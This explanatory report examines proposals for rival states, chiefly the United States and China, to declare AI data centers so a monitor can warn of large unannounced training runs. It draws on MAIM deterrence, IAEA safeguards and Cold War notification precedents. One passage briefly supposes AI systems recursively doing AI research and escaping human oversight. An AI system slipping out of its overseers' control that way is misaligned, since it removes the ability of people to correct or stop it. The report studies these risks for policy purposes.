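# Monitoring Declared AI Data Centers as Early Warning Between Rival States

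## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Monitoring declared AI data centers for early warning is a proposed arrangement between rival states, chiefly the United States and China. Each government would disclose the location and computing capacity of its large AI data centers. A monitor (the rival itself, a joint team, a third state, an international agency or a private body) would watch those sites and tell the other side when a large, unexpected training run began. The rival would then have time to ask for an explanation, negotiate or prepare. As of December 2026, no such arrangement exists for AI. There are only scattered proposals, which draw on deterrence theory, treaty verification and the measures nuclear powers use to try to avoid accidental war.

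Some strategists think that a government will sabotage or strike a rival's AI project if it sees that the rival is close to building vastly more capable AI. The proposal is meant to address the risk that such a government, relying only on its spies and satellites, will hit the wrong target or find the right one too late.

### Chips, data centers and training runs

An AI chip is a processor built to carry out the enormous number of multiplications and additions in AI models, many at a time. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, lists Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2 among the chips at major sites. Analysts often measure capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same work. Frontier development takes thousands of AI chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to *An International Agreement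 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival.

An AI data center is the industrial site that houses such chips, links them together, powers them and removes their heat. Epoch AI says these sites range from under 50 megawatts, enough for a small city such as Albany, New York, to more than 1,000. One of the largest, OpenAI's Stargate Abilene in Texas, will use as much electricity as the population of Seattle, occupy a plot larger than 450 soccer fields and cost $32 billion, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. It will have more than 250 times the computing power of the supercomputer that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports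 that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

The chips in these data centers do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training creates a model or substantially improves it. A model is essentially a list of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. During a training run, the model repeatedly produces outputs, an algorithm scores them, and each weight shifts slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as when a chatbot answers a customer's question, and it doesn't change the weights. The same chips can often do either job, which causes much of the problem, because the two uses look alike from outside the building.

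Specialists measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed over the whole run. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report, an expert review outlined in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. An H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training. At half that rate, 50,000 of them together perform 2.5 × 10^19 operations a second and would take four million seconds, or about 46 days, to reach 10^26 FLOP. The hope of early warning rests on the fact that a run this large occupies a building full of power-hungry machines for weeks.

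### Why a government might sabotage a rival's project

The best-known version of the fear comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They called the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). Later that year, Hendrycks and Khoja restated the argument and replied to its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

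The argument begins with what a state could do with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. A state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers might field new weapons faster than anyone could copy or counter them. It might even find a way to neutralize other countries' nuclear forces. Promises of restraint would do little to reassure rivals. In the authors' example, Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use the system only for peaceful purposes.

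Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of the thesis, point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think a lead that small could still matter because of what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved and each generation designs the next at machine speed. A country that began first might pull away before the other caught up. It might also lose control of the AI it had built, because human oversight would be weakest at that point. Other states therefore fear a rival's loss of control as much as its success, and even its allies would have cause for alarm.

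Frontier AI projects are vulnerable to disruption. Their data centers are too large and too hot to put underground easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and effort that a company in a race would rather spend on getting ahead. Governments therefore have both a motive and the means to disrupt a threatening project, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect this knowledge to deter bids for dominance. Under MAIM, a rival acts first, against the project itself, whereas nuclear MAD depends on retaliation after an attack.

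Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to doubt that any of this would happen. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not work. Both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government would be especially ready to do so again if a rival's AI were evidently improving itself rapidly. The first doubt is the weakest because, unlike the one about nuclear weapons, it fades as AI systems improve.

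Critics have also attacked the comparison with nuclear deterrence. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney observe that a nuclear attack is a clear red line, while AI progress offers no line as clear. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a fully automated research effort would be a clear enough line, and that vague lines can deter too. For example, no rival has tried to find out exactly how large a cyberattack on American infrastructure would provoke a nuclear response.

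The case for early warning holds whoever wins this argument, as long as there is a fair chance that a frightened and badly informed government would attack. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, who reject MAIM as a policy, worry that poor intelligence could lead to a premature attack.

### What the authors of MAIM ask for

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want sabotage to be part of an escalation ladder, a sequence of responses that runs from mild interference to severe, so that the target can understand each step as a warning and change course before the next. They also want governments to discuss which activities would provoke a response, and several states to agree on transparency and verification measures, such as checks on the location of chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centers.

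The transparency is meant to help states tell potential targets apart. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) quotes the original paper on the need to "distinguish between destabilizing AI projects and acceptable use", which would lower the risk of attacks on data centers that "merely run consumer-facing AI services". Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a minimal version of MAIM needs no treaty, but they consider the versions with verification more stable because states with poor visibility are more likely to escalate early or by mistake.

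Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are more critical of a world of mutual sabotage threats and rate its risk of war as high, but they similarly think it stays stable only if each side can see well into the other's projects. They also note that security at the leading projects would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, yet weak enough for rival states to look in. Agreed monitoring could in principle avoid this problem, because a host could keep strong security against thieves and still show the rival an agreed set of facts.

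### Spying, striking or asking

Without such an agreement, a government has to rely on spies and its national technical means, which are its own satellites, signals interception and other remote intelligence. Large buildings are easy enough to find, but AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", as Rendall and colleagues put it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a public database that tracks construction through satellite imagery, permits and other open sources. At its launch, the database covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that customers had received by late 2025, so most of the chips were elsewhere. Photographs of a site's roof and cooling plant also don't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or serving customers.

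A government in this position may attack a harmless site or miss a dangerous project. Arnold's AI Frontiers essay gives an example of how the first error could happen. American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and infer a surge toward superintelligence, when the chips are for a nationwide cloud computing service. A government determined never to miss a dangerous project must act on weaker evidence and will attack more harmless sites, so only better information can reduce both errors at once.

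A mistake could have serious consequences. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, a 2025 study of defense planning, warns that a gap in AI capability could lead to strikes on an adversary's AI infrastructure, and leaves open how escalatory such a strike would be. With only intelligence to go on, an alarmed government can wait for more or act on what it has. Monitoring would also let it ask the host and have some way to check the answer.

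### A notice and a question

Suppose the United States has declared a data center where a company runs a chatbot. The declaration lists its location and its capacity of 50,000 chips, and the company has promised to announce any training run above an agreed size. One Monday, the monitor's instruments suggest that nearly all the chips have started working in step, hour after hour, as they would in training. The company has not announced a run. The monitor checks its equipment and, the next day, notifies both governments that a large training run appears to have begun at the site and that its purpose is unknown.

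Beijing asks Washington about the run. The company may have started a planned run early and neglected the paperwork, in which case it files the notice late and admits an inspector. Or Washington may refuse to discuss it, and Beijing draws its own conclusions from the refusal. Either way, about six weeks of the run remain if it is the size calculated above. Beijing can learn from the notice where to look and whom to ask while there may still be time for the answer to matter, but it cannot learn what the finished model will be able to do.

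The closest published proposal to this scene is in *Proving the Negative* (2026) by Mark Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada. Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. A jointly governed secretariat would receive narrow, tamper-evident records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories, and request access when something didn't match. The agreement would go further than a warning system because it would also forbid undeclared runs above the threshold. But its aim is warning, which Daley calls "a weaker bargain than a capability cap", since both sides could keep building, with less risk of surprise. He doesn't count it as warning if a system detects a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, though the detection still provides information.

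Scher and colleagues propose much the same measures as a step toward a very different goal, a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. They sketch a hypothetical path to it in stages. In the second stage, before any limit on training applies, the United States and China exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports cover each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, and the locations and capacities of data centers, but leave out weights and algorithms. The two governments also notify each other before large training runs and open secure channels between senior officials. People who want AI development to continue and people who want it to stop can therefore support the same early measures for a while.

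It is harder to say whether the leading state would take that step. Daley thinks reciprocal warning is attractive when both sides expect to keep developing AI and neither believes that a small lead will become a lasting monopoly. If a lead might prove decisive, the leading state has a strong reason to hide it. The MAIM argument assumes such a lead, so the leader would least want to be watched when the fear of attack is greatest. Hendrycks and Khoja have a partial answer: the threat of sabotage would make the leader prefer inspection to secrecy. That could be right, but cooperation would then depend on the danger it is supposed to reduce, and in some cases a warning might hasten the attack it was meant to prevent.

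### Where the idea comes from, and where it stands

Few parts of the proposal are new. The idea of a confidence-building measure, a step that states take, alone or together, to build trust and prevent inadvertent conflict, comes from nuclear risk reduction. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, recommended such measures for military AI and listed transparency, notification and monitoring as their usual ingredients. The inspectors and declarations come from treaty verification, which adversaries have practiced for decades. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that monitoring could reassure adversaries that no secret clusters or training runs exist. It also raises the idea of "a new START for AI", named after the treaties that cut American and Russian nuclear arsenals. The argument for urgency comes from deterrence theory, by way of MAIM.

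Governments have so far adopted very little of this. In September 2026 the United States proposed an AI incident alert system to China, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). At the time of that report, China had not said whether it would accept. In November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but neither side explained how that would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Neither step puts monitors in data centers. The technical mechanisms are also unfinished. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a late November paper by Chinese and Western researchers, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) judge that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and that arrangements acceptable to both countries still need research and testing.

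## How does early warning differ from checking compliance?

Most of the proposed tools for monitoring AI data centers are designed to catch a state breaking an agreement. Many of them could also give early warning, but they would have to meet different requirements. Compliance verification means gathering evidence on whether a party has kept an agreed rule. Early warning means learning of a worrying development, which may be perfectly legal, soon enough to ask about it, negotiate or prepare.

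### One training run, two purposes

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will carry out a training run larger than 10^26 FLOP. The 50,000-chip American data center in the earlier example would reach that limit after about 46 days. An inspector checking compliance wants to know whether the run crossed the limit, which cannot happen before day 46. Proof that arrives two months after the breach is still useful, because China can use it to demand a remedy or to justify abandoning the limit. A Chinese official who wants early warning would rather know in the first week what the data center is doing and whether it is a cause for concern.

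The inspector and the official may also judge the same run differently. A run that stops at 9 × 10^25 FLOP complies with the rule, but it may frighten China if it produces a system that can do AI research unaided. Training a weather model with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP breaks the rule but threatens nobody. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this limit on their own work in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a long technical study from RAND. An inspector may show that training a model took fewer operations than the rule permits, but someone still has to work out whether the rule addresses the danger it was written for.

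Without a limit, the inspector has nothing to check, but the official's question still matters. The official still needs some understanding with the Americans about what the monitor should report. Otherwise the monitor must either report every large job on the chips or use its own judgment to choose among them, and the two governments would soon be arguing about its choices.

A finding of violation needs stronger evidence than a warning because it is an accusation. Governments may respond with sanctions or by leaving the agreement, so the evidence has to persuade third states even though the accused will contest it. Jennekens (1988) recalled in *IAEA safeguards* that the drafters of the modern nuclear inspection rules wanted inspections to be objective and technically and legally correct. Jennekens was running inspections at the time for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which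 checks civilian nuclear sites around the world. A warning needs only enough evidence to justify a question. For example, it would be enough to know that nearly all the chips at a site began working in step on Monday, even though this doesn't show why they did.

A rule also changes what a refusal to answer means. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could presume a violation when a party won't cooperate, and nuclear non-proliferation offers a precedent. Without a rule, the rival learns from a refusal only that the host doesn't want to answer.

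Mistakes in early warning also have different consequences from mistakes in checking compliance. When checking compliance, a false accusation can wreck an agreement that both sides were keeping, and a missed violation lets one side gain while the other holds back. In early warning, a missed warning leaves a government surprised, perhaps more so because hearing nothing had reassured it. The harm from a false alarm depends almost entirely on how the recipient responds. If the recipient asks a question, the false alarm causes some embarrassment and takes up a few days of officials' time. If it launches a cyberattack, the warning system has helped cause the attack that its designers hoped to prevent.

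### How nuclear inspectors combine the two

The IAEA has had to both verify compliance and provide early warning for half a century. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's safeguards, which are inspections and accounting checks. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, quotes their formal objective as the "timely detection" of any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material from peaceful use, and deterrence "by the risk of early detection". Detecting diversion verifies compliance because diversion breaks a rule. Requiring that detection be "timely" adds a warning function, because inspectors should find out before the material is made into a bomb.

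The agency turned this objective into a timetable with the help of three terms, which the IAEA defined in its *Safeguards Glossary* of 2001:

- A **significant quantity** is the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture.
- **Conversion time** is the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal components of a bomb, assuming that it has already built and tested everything else.
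- A **timeliness goal** is the agency's target for the longest time between a diversion and its detection. It determines how often inspectors check.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds such as oxide | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
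| The same, in irradiated (spent) fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA kept the quantities and conversion times in its 2022 edition and still tied the frequency of most inspections to timeliness goals. The 2001 rules allowed longer goals in a state where the IAEA had concluded there was no secret nuclear activity.

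A state would need one to three months to extract 8 kg of plutonium from spent reactor fuel and shape it into bomb components. Inspectors aim to detect a diversion within three months, so they have to check the fuel at least four times a year. Once a reprocessing plant has separated the plutonium and turned it into oxide powder, making the components would take one to three weeks. The detection goal then falls to one month, and inspectors have to check twelve times a year, because the same amount of plutonium now puts the state much closer to a bomb. Cameras and seals help cover the days between visits.

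Cochran objected that the one-month goal for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal is far longer than the seven to ten days a state would need to convert it into weapon components. A state that took the metal the day after an inspection could finish the components about three weeks before the inspectors came back. Cochran considered seven to ten days realistic because Los Alamos seems to have made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Tight budgets and resistance from member states also kept inspections less frequent than the goals require.

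The same arithmetic applies to the rest of the table. Lead time is the time between an alarm and the last moment when anyone can stop or answer the feared development. A state planning a diversion would do best to act just after an inspection, so the lead time inspectors can count on is the conversion time minus the interval between visits. For plutonium oxide, that is at most three weeks minus a month, a shortfall of more than a week. For spent fuel and low-enriched uranium, it is zero at best. Even inspectors who met every goal exactly could not count on any lead time. This calculation overstates the problem somewhat, because conversion time leaves out transport and final assembly, few states would have everything else ready, and inspectors can sometimes arrive unannounced. Still, the system relies more on deterring cheats through fear of early detection than on guaranteeing time to respond.

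Cochran also complained that a month is too short. The agency's staff would struggle to report to its board, and the board to the UN Security Council, before the state had its components. This may be the more useful criticism for an AI warning system, because detecting a training run before it ends doesn't help if governments need longer than the remaining weeks to arrange a meeting.

### Audit or alarm

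People inside the nuclear safeguards system have long disagreed about whether its main purpose is to confirm compliance or to give early warning. According to Jennekens, some experts saw safeguards as a retrospective check, like an outside auditor's confirmation of a company's accounts, while others stressed catching a diversion of nuclear material in time. Jennekens favored assurance, arguing that rigorous proof of good behavior would deter cheating anyway and that more states would accept this approach. In an account from the early 1980s, the IAEA likewise described safeguards as valuable mainly as evidence that a country was keeping its obligations, and called deterrence through early detection "subsidiary".

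Twenty years later the emphasis had shifted. In a 2002 IAEA booklet, the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, called safeguards a confidence-building measure, "an early warning mechanism" and a trigger for other international responses. By then the agency had learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons program while under a full safeguards agreement. Inspectors had concentrated on the material and activities that states declared, and they missed the danger elsewhere. IAEA (2015) also described early detection as a way to "alert the world". Still, the agency gives warning by checking compliance with a rule.

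Nothing like the table above exists for AI. Cochran recounts that an IAEA advisory group spent several years on the nuclear numbers before proposing them in 1977, and then only as provisional guidelines. The group had to decide how much material mattered, how soon inspectors should detect a diversion, how likely they should be to detect it, and how often a false alarm was tolerable. Governments that want warning about AI would have to answer similar questions, but their threshold would be the size of a training run instead of kilograms of plutonium. They would also have to revise that threshold as developers learned to do more with less computation.

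### Why most alarms would be false

The tolerable rate of false alarms is easy to overlook, and it matters most when the danger is rare. In an invented example, the world's declared data centers carry out 500 large training runs a year, one of them dangerous. The monitor's instruments detect a dangerous run 95 percent of the time, but they also raise an alarm over 2 percent of the harmless runs, or about ten a year.

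In an average year the 499 harmless runs produce 499 × 0.02, or about 10, false alarms. The dangerous run produces 0.95 of a true one. The chance that any given alarm is true is therefore

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 9.98) ≈ 0.09, or 9 percent.

The monitor raises about ten false alarms for each true one, even though its instruments are rarely wrong about any single run. If a dangerous run occurs only once in ten years, the ratio rises to about a hundred to one. Nuclear standards would not solve the problem. The IAEA gave 5 percent or less as its usual false-alarm probability in 2001, and 1 percent as an example in 2022. Even at 1 percent, the monitor would raise about five false alarms for each true one.

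An alarm should open an inquiry, because a government that treated every alarm as proof would be wrong about ten times in eleven. Suppose the inquiry is no more accurate than the instruments, clearing 98 percent of harmless runs and confirming 95 percent of dangerous ones, and that its errors are independent of the instruments' errors. About one false alarm would then get past the inquiry every five years, and the chance that a confirmed alarm is true would rise from 9 percent to about 82 percent. But the chance of missing the dangerous run would double, to about 10 percent, and the inquiry would use up some of the lead time. The gain would be smaller if the inquiry repeated the instruments' mistakes, for example by relying on the same faulty sensor.

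Nuclear inspectors already work in roughly this way. When records conflict with each other or with what inspectors see, the IAEA calls it a discrepancy and looks for an innocent explanation. A discrepancy that nobody can explain may lead to a finding that material is missing. A large discrepancy or a refusal to let inspectors in counts as a possible anomaly, an unusual condition that might result from diversion. If the state's explanations remain inadequate, the agency can consult the state and seek a special inspection, with access beyond the routine.

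The absence of an alarm would also be useful. On the same numbers, it lowers the chance that a given run is dangerous from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 10,000. A nervous government might benefit more from this steady reassurance than from the alarms, provided it believes that the monitor covers all the large runs at declared sites. The reassurance would not extend to undeclared sites.

### What the AI verification papers are trying to detect

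A false alarm in a warning system may be a correct finding in a compliance system. If an agreement requires a company to announce a run and it doesn't, an inspector is right to report the breach even if the run is harmless. The published AI work is mostly about compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats verification as a way to gain confidence that states are following the rules, typically by detecting violations. It also notes that a monitor would find it harder to judge the capabilities of a secret system used only inside a company than those of a released one. Under the MAIM argument, rivals would most want warning about these secret systems.

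Baker and colleagues define verification as checking that all parties follow agreed rules. They divide the task into confirming that declared uses of AI chips comply and that there are no undeclared uses at known or hidden data centers. They describe six largely independent ways to do this. Three rely on hardware. The others, which rely on people, are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The methods that rely on people could offer some assurance with little preparation. A determined state could probably get around the hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress.

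Early warning from declared data centers would need only part of this program, chiefly an account of all the computing at known sites. It could also rely on rougher evidence. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to be able to identify the models, data and code involved and test them against a rule. A monitor giving early warning only has to notice that something large and unexpected has begun, and can leave the rest to the inquiry. To discourage invented allegations, Baker and colleagues also suggest rewarding whistleblowers only after independent confirmation, but a government could reasonably ask a question based on an unconfirmed insider tip.

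Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) come closer to early warning in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Their ten methods, which range from satellite images to chips that report unauthorized use, are all ways to catch a state that is actively hiding a forbidden data center or training run. But they want these methods to provide "early and reliable warning signs", a phrase they connect with a 1946 report on nuclear agreements. They use "early" to mean before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage, and "reliable" to mean that the violation would very probably come to light.

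This definition of reliability leaves out false alarms, so a monitor that raised the alarm over every training run in the world would satisfy it. Wasil and colleagues recommend combining methods so that one method's strengths cover another's weaknesses. That makes sense for catching cheats, but for early warning, much depends on how the monitor combines them. If all ten methods could examine each of the 499 harmless runs, each method had an independent 2 percent false-alarm rate, and any one method could trigger a notice, the monitor would raise about 91 false alarms a year. If a notice required at least two methods to agree, the monitor would raise about 8 but miss more of the dangerous runs.

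### Can there be a trigger without a rule?

Critics can object that if every training run is legal, the parties have no agreed test for which ones should trigger a warning. The host will call its run routine, the rival will call it a bid for dominance, and the monitor will have no agreed rule to settle the dispute by. Wildeford and Delaney's complaint that AI progress offers no clear red line also applies here.

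States have agreed to share information about military activity without agreeing to limit it. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to announce certain missile launches in advance, in an agreement that did not cap launches. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recounts that the Open Skies Treaty let its members fly observation aircraft to collect data on some military capabilities and activities. The treaty did not limit the forces that the aircraft photographed, and the United States and Russia have both since left it. In both cases, governments had to agree on an event that each could recognize, such as a launch, but not on whether the activity was dangerous. For AI, the event could be the start of a training run above a set size, or a mismatch between what a site's owner declares and what the instruments show.

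The reply succeeds, but it brings back a small amount of compliance checking, because a promise to announce large runs is itself a rule that a host can break. This rule would be easier to check than a limit on dangerous AI, because the monitor would not have to judge whether a run was acceptable. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about other narrow rules. For example, inspectors can check a cap on how much computing power a state owns by looking for undeclared chips, without examining what the chips are doing.

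Training runs are also harder to check from a distance than missile launches. The United States and the Soviet Union used their own radar to detect missile tests that broke a treaty, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). A state can check a launch notice in the same way, but it cannot reliably tell from outside whether a data center has begun an unannounced training run. Checking even a bare promise to announce training runs would therefore require instruments or inspectors at the site.

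## Have rival states shared warning before, and what have the United States and China agreed on AI?

Rival states have sometimes agreed to share warnings, even when they had recently fought each other or had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other. Their experience concerns troops, missiles and aircraft, but it is the best available guide to which arrangements last. It also helps in judging the modest AI agreement that the United States and China reached in 2026.

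### Americans in the Sinai passes

The closest precedent began in February 1976, when American civilians started watching the Mitla and Giddi mountain passes in the Sinai desert and telling both Egypt and Israel what they saw. The two countries had fought in 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973, and the last war began with a surprise attack on Israel. In September 1975, Israel had agreed to pull its forces out of the passes, which were the main routes for an army crossing the hills of the western Sinai. Israel feared that Egyptian tanks would come through before it could call up its reserves, while Egypt feared that the Israelis would return.

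UN peacekeepers patrolled a buffer zone around the passes. Egypt and Israel could each run one surveillance station there, with up to 250 people. The United States added three small watch stations and laid fields of unattended sensors that detected passing people and vehicles. The agreement allowed no more than 200 American civilians.

The Americans had to tell Egypt, Israel and the UN force immediately if they saw armed forces moving into either pass or preparing to do so. They also checked who and what entered and left the Egyptian and Israeli stations, and had to report if either station did anything other than surveillance. The same small team therefore gave early warning and verified compliance.

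No attack came, and the violations the Americans reported were mostly minor. It is hard to say how much credit the Americans deserve, because Egypt was moving toward peace for its own reasons and UN troops stood between the armies. Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in March 1979. Israeli forces withdrew from the area in early 1980, and the warning stations closed because nobody needed them any more. Some of the Americans stayed until 1982 to check the treaty's limits on forces, and a multinational force then took over.

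A monitor at a data center could copy much of this design. Both governments received the same reports at the same time, so each knew what the Americans had told the other. Each also had its own station and could check the Americans' reports for itself. The United States promised to leave if both governments asked, but neither could require this on its own. The passes were empty, so any tank there was out of place. This condition would be much harder to copy, because a data center is normally full of busy chips.

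The arrangement also depended on a third country that both sides would accept. The United States cannot play that part between itself and China.

### Notices between Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union had no such third party, so they exchanged messages directly. A hotline had connected their leaders since 1963, but it was for emergencies. In the 1980s two American senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, pressed for a channel that officials would use routinely. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital, and both opened the following spring.

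Each government staffs its own center around the clock. The two centers exchange messages in set formats over a dedicated link and do no monitoring themselves. One of their standing tasks comes from the missile-launch agreement of May 1988, which requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice before it launches an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, and to state the planned date, launch area and target area. The other side can then compare the notice with what its radars and satellites detect.

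The centers began with a few kinds of message and took on more as the two governments signed new treaties. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023. Russia suspended its part in the treaty that February, during its war in Ukraine, and stopped sending most of the data. But it said it would keep sending the much simpler notices of missile launches under the 1988 agreement.

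The centers have also handled incidents, under an arrangement much like the new US-China one. In 2013, Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed that their governments could use the centers' link for messages about cyberattacks. In October 2016, the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. Moscow received the message, but the two governments continued to disagree about who had done what.

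China also agreed in 2009 to exchange launch notices with Russia. In September 2024, it told the United States in advance about an intercontinental missile test over the Pacific, although the two countries had no comparable agreement.

Advance notice is useful only if it reaches the people who will see the event. In January 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket to study the northern lights. It had told Russia beforehand, but the notice never reached the crews of the Russian warning radars, who thought the rocket might be an American missile. Officers brought Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorize a nuclear strike. The alarm ended within minutes, once it was clear the rocket was not heading for Russia.

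### A shared screen for New Year's Eve

By the late 1990s, American officials also worried about how aging Russian warning systems would behave in 2000, because many computers stored only the last two digits of the year. Operators in Moscow might mistake a blank or garbled screen for a sign of an attack.

The United States and Russia set up a temporary Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability at an Air Force base in Colorado. For a few weeks around the New Year, about 20 Russian officers sat beside American officers and watched missile-warning data from the American network, with a telephone link to Moscow. If a Russian system had shown missiles that the American one did not, the officers could have told their commanders within minutes. There was no false alarm over the New Year, and the center closed as planned.

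It nearly didn't open, because Russia broke off the talks in the spring of 1999 in protest at NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia and came back only that autumn, a few months before the deadline. The exchange also ran mainly in one direction. The Americans chose what to show, on American soil, and the Russians had to trust that it was accurate.

In June 2000, Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin tried to make the idea permanent by signing an agreement for a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where Americans and Russians would work together all year. Each government would supply data on missile and space rocket launches from its own warning systems. An officer who saw something odd in one country's data could have checked it immediately against the other's.

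The center never opened. The two governments argued over whether Russia could tax the American equipment and who would pay if something went wrong. They then quarreled over missile defense, and later presidents promised to revive the project but did not. Neither government rejected the idea, but unlike the Year 2000 center, the project had no fixed deadline, so officials could leave the small problems unsolved year after year. Placing equipment or staff at a foreign data center would raise the same questions of tax and liability, and harder ones about protecting secrets.

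### Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty went further by letting states fly over and photograph each other's territory. Its members signed it in 1992, and it took effect in 2002. States gave at least 72 hours' notice of a flight, and officials from the observed country came along. The treaty limited the cameras to a resolution of about 30 centimeters, enough to tell a tank from a truck. Any member could obtain copies of the pictures.

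The 34 members carried out more than 1,500 flights. Countries without good satellites gained the most, because they could take their own pictures instead of relying on an ally's. Flights could also signal political support, as in December 2018, when the United States and several allies made a special flight over Ukraine shortly after Russia fired on and seized three Ukrainian naval vessels.

The treaty's two most powerful members left over disputes about access, while the others stayed. Russia restricted the length of flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory on the Baltic, and refused flights near its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia. The United States called these violations, imposed its own restrictions and left in November 2020. Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to pass their pictures to the United States, did not get the assurances it wanted,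 and left in December 2021.

The United States could leave without losing much information because its satellites already photographed Russia. A government with good national technical means may give up shared information over a dispute that a less well-equipped one would tolerate. Satellites could not replace monitors inside data centers, so even the strongest state might lose information it could not easily recover if it left an AI arrangement.

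### Why some arrangements lasted

The Sinai stations lasted until peace made them unnecessary, and the launch notices have continued through the end of the Soviet Union and a major war in Europe. Both arrangements covered events that are easy to recognize, such as a tank in a pass or a missile leaving its silo. Each government could also check what the other side or the Americans told it, using a surveillance station in the Sinai and radars and satellites for missile launches. A false report would probably have been discovered, so there was little to gain by sending one.

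Neither the Sinai stations nor the launch notices required a government to open a place where it kept its most valuable secrets. The stations stood in a buffer zone that both armies had left, and a launch notice reveals only what the other side will see for itself a day later. American and Soviet inspectors did work at each other's missile plants, but only under a treaty that banned a whole class of missiles.

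A handful of cases cannot prove much, and the arrangements that lasted may be the ones that required the least of states. A state loses almost nothing by announcing a missile launch, which also limits how useful the notices are. They help prevent panic over a routine test, but no government would use them to announce a surprise attack.

A large training run, like a missile launch, is a recognizable event that a state could notify a rival about. But if the rival could not check the run from outside, it would have to rely on trust much more than it would with a notice of a missile launch.

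### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first formal talks on AI. That November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Talks resumed under Donald Trump. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026 the two countries agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

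On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country alert the other to AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc reported that Bessent described the alert system as a communication channel, not a treaty. The American side kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although Beijing had long wanted to reopen that issue. Li Chenggang, China's trade negotiator, called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up.

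Officials who normally negotiate tariffs handled the AI dialogue. Bessent came with the US trade representative, and He Lifeng, the vice premier responsible for trade talks with Washington, led the Chinese delegation. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said this had been the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, and that follow-up would continue there, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This arrangement keeps AI close to the talks in which the leaders were making the most progress, but it also means that trade disputes could disrupt the AI dialogue.

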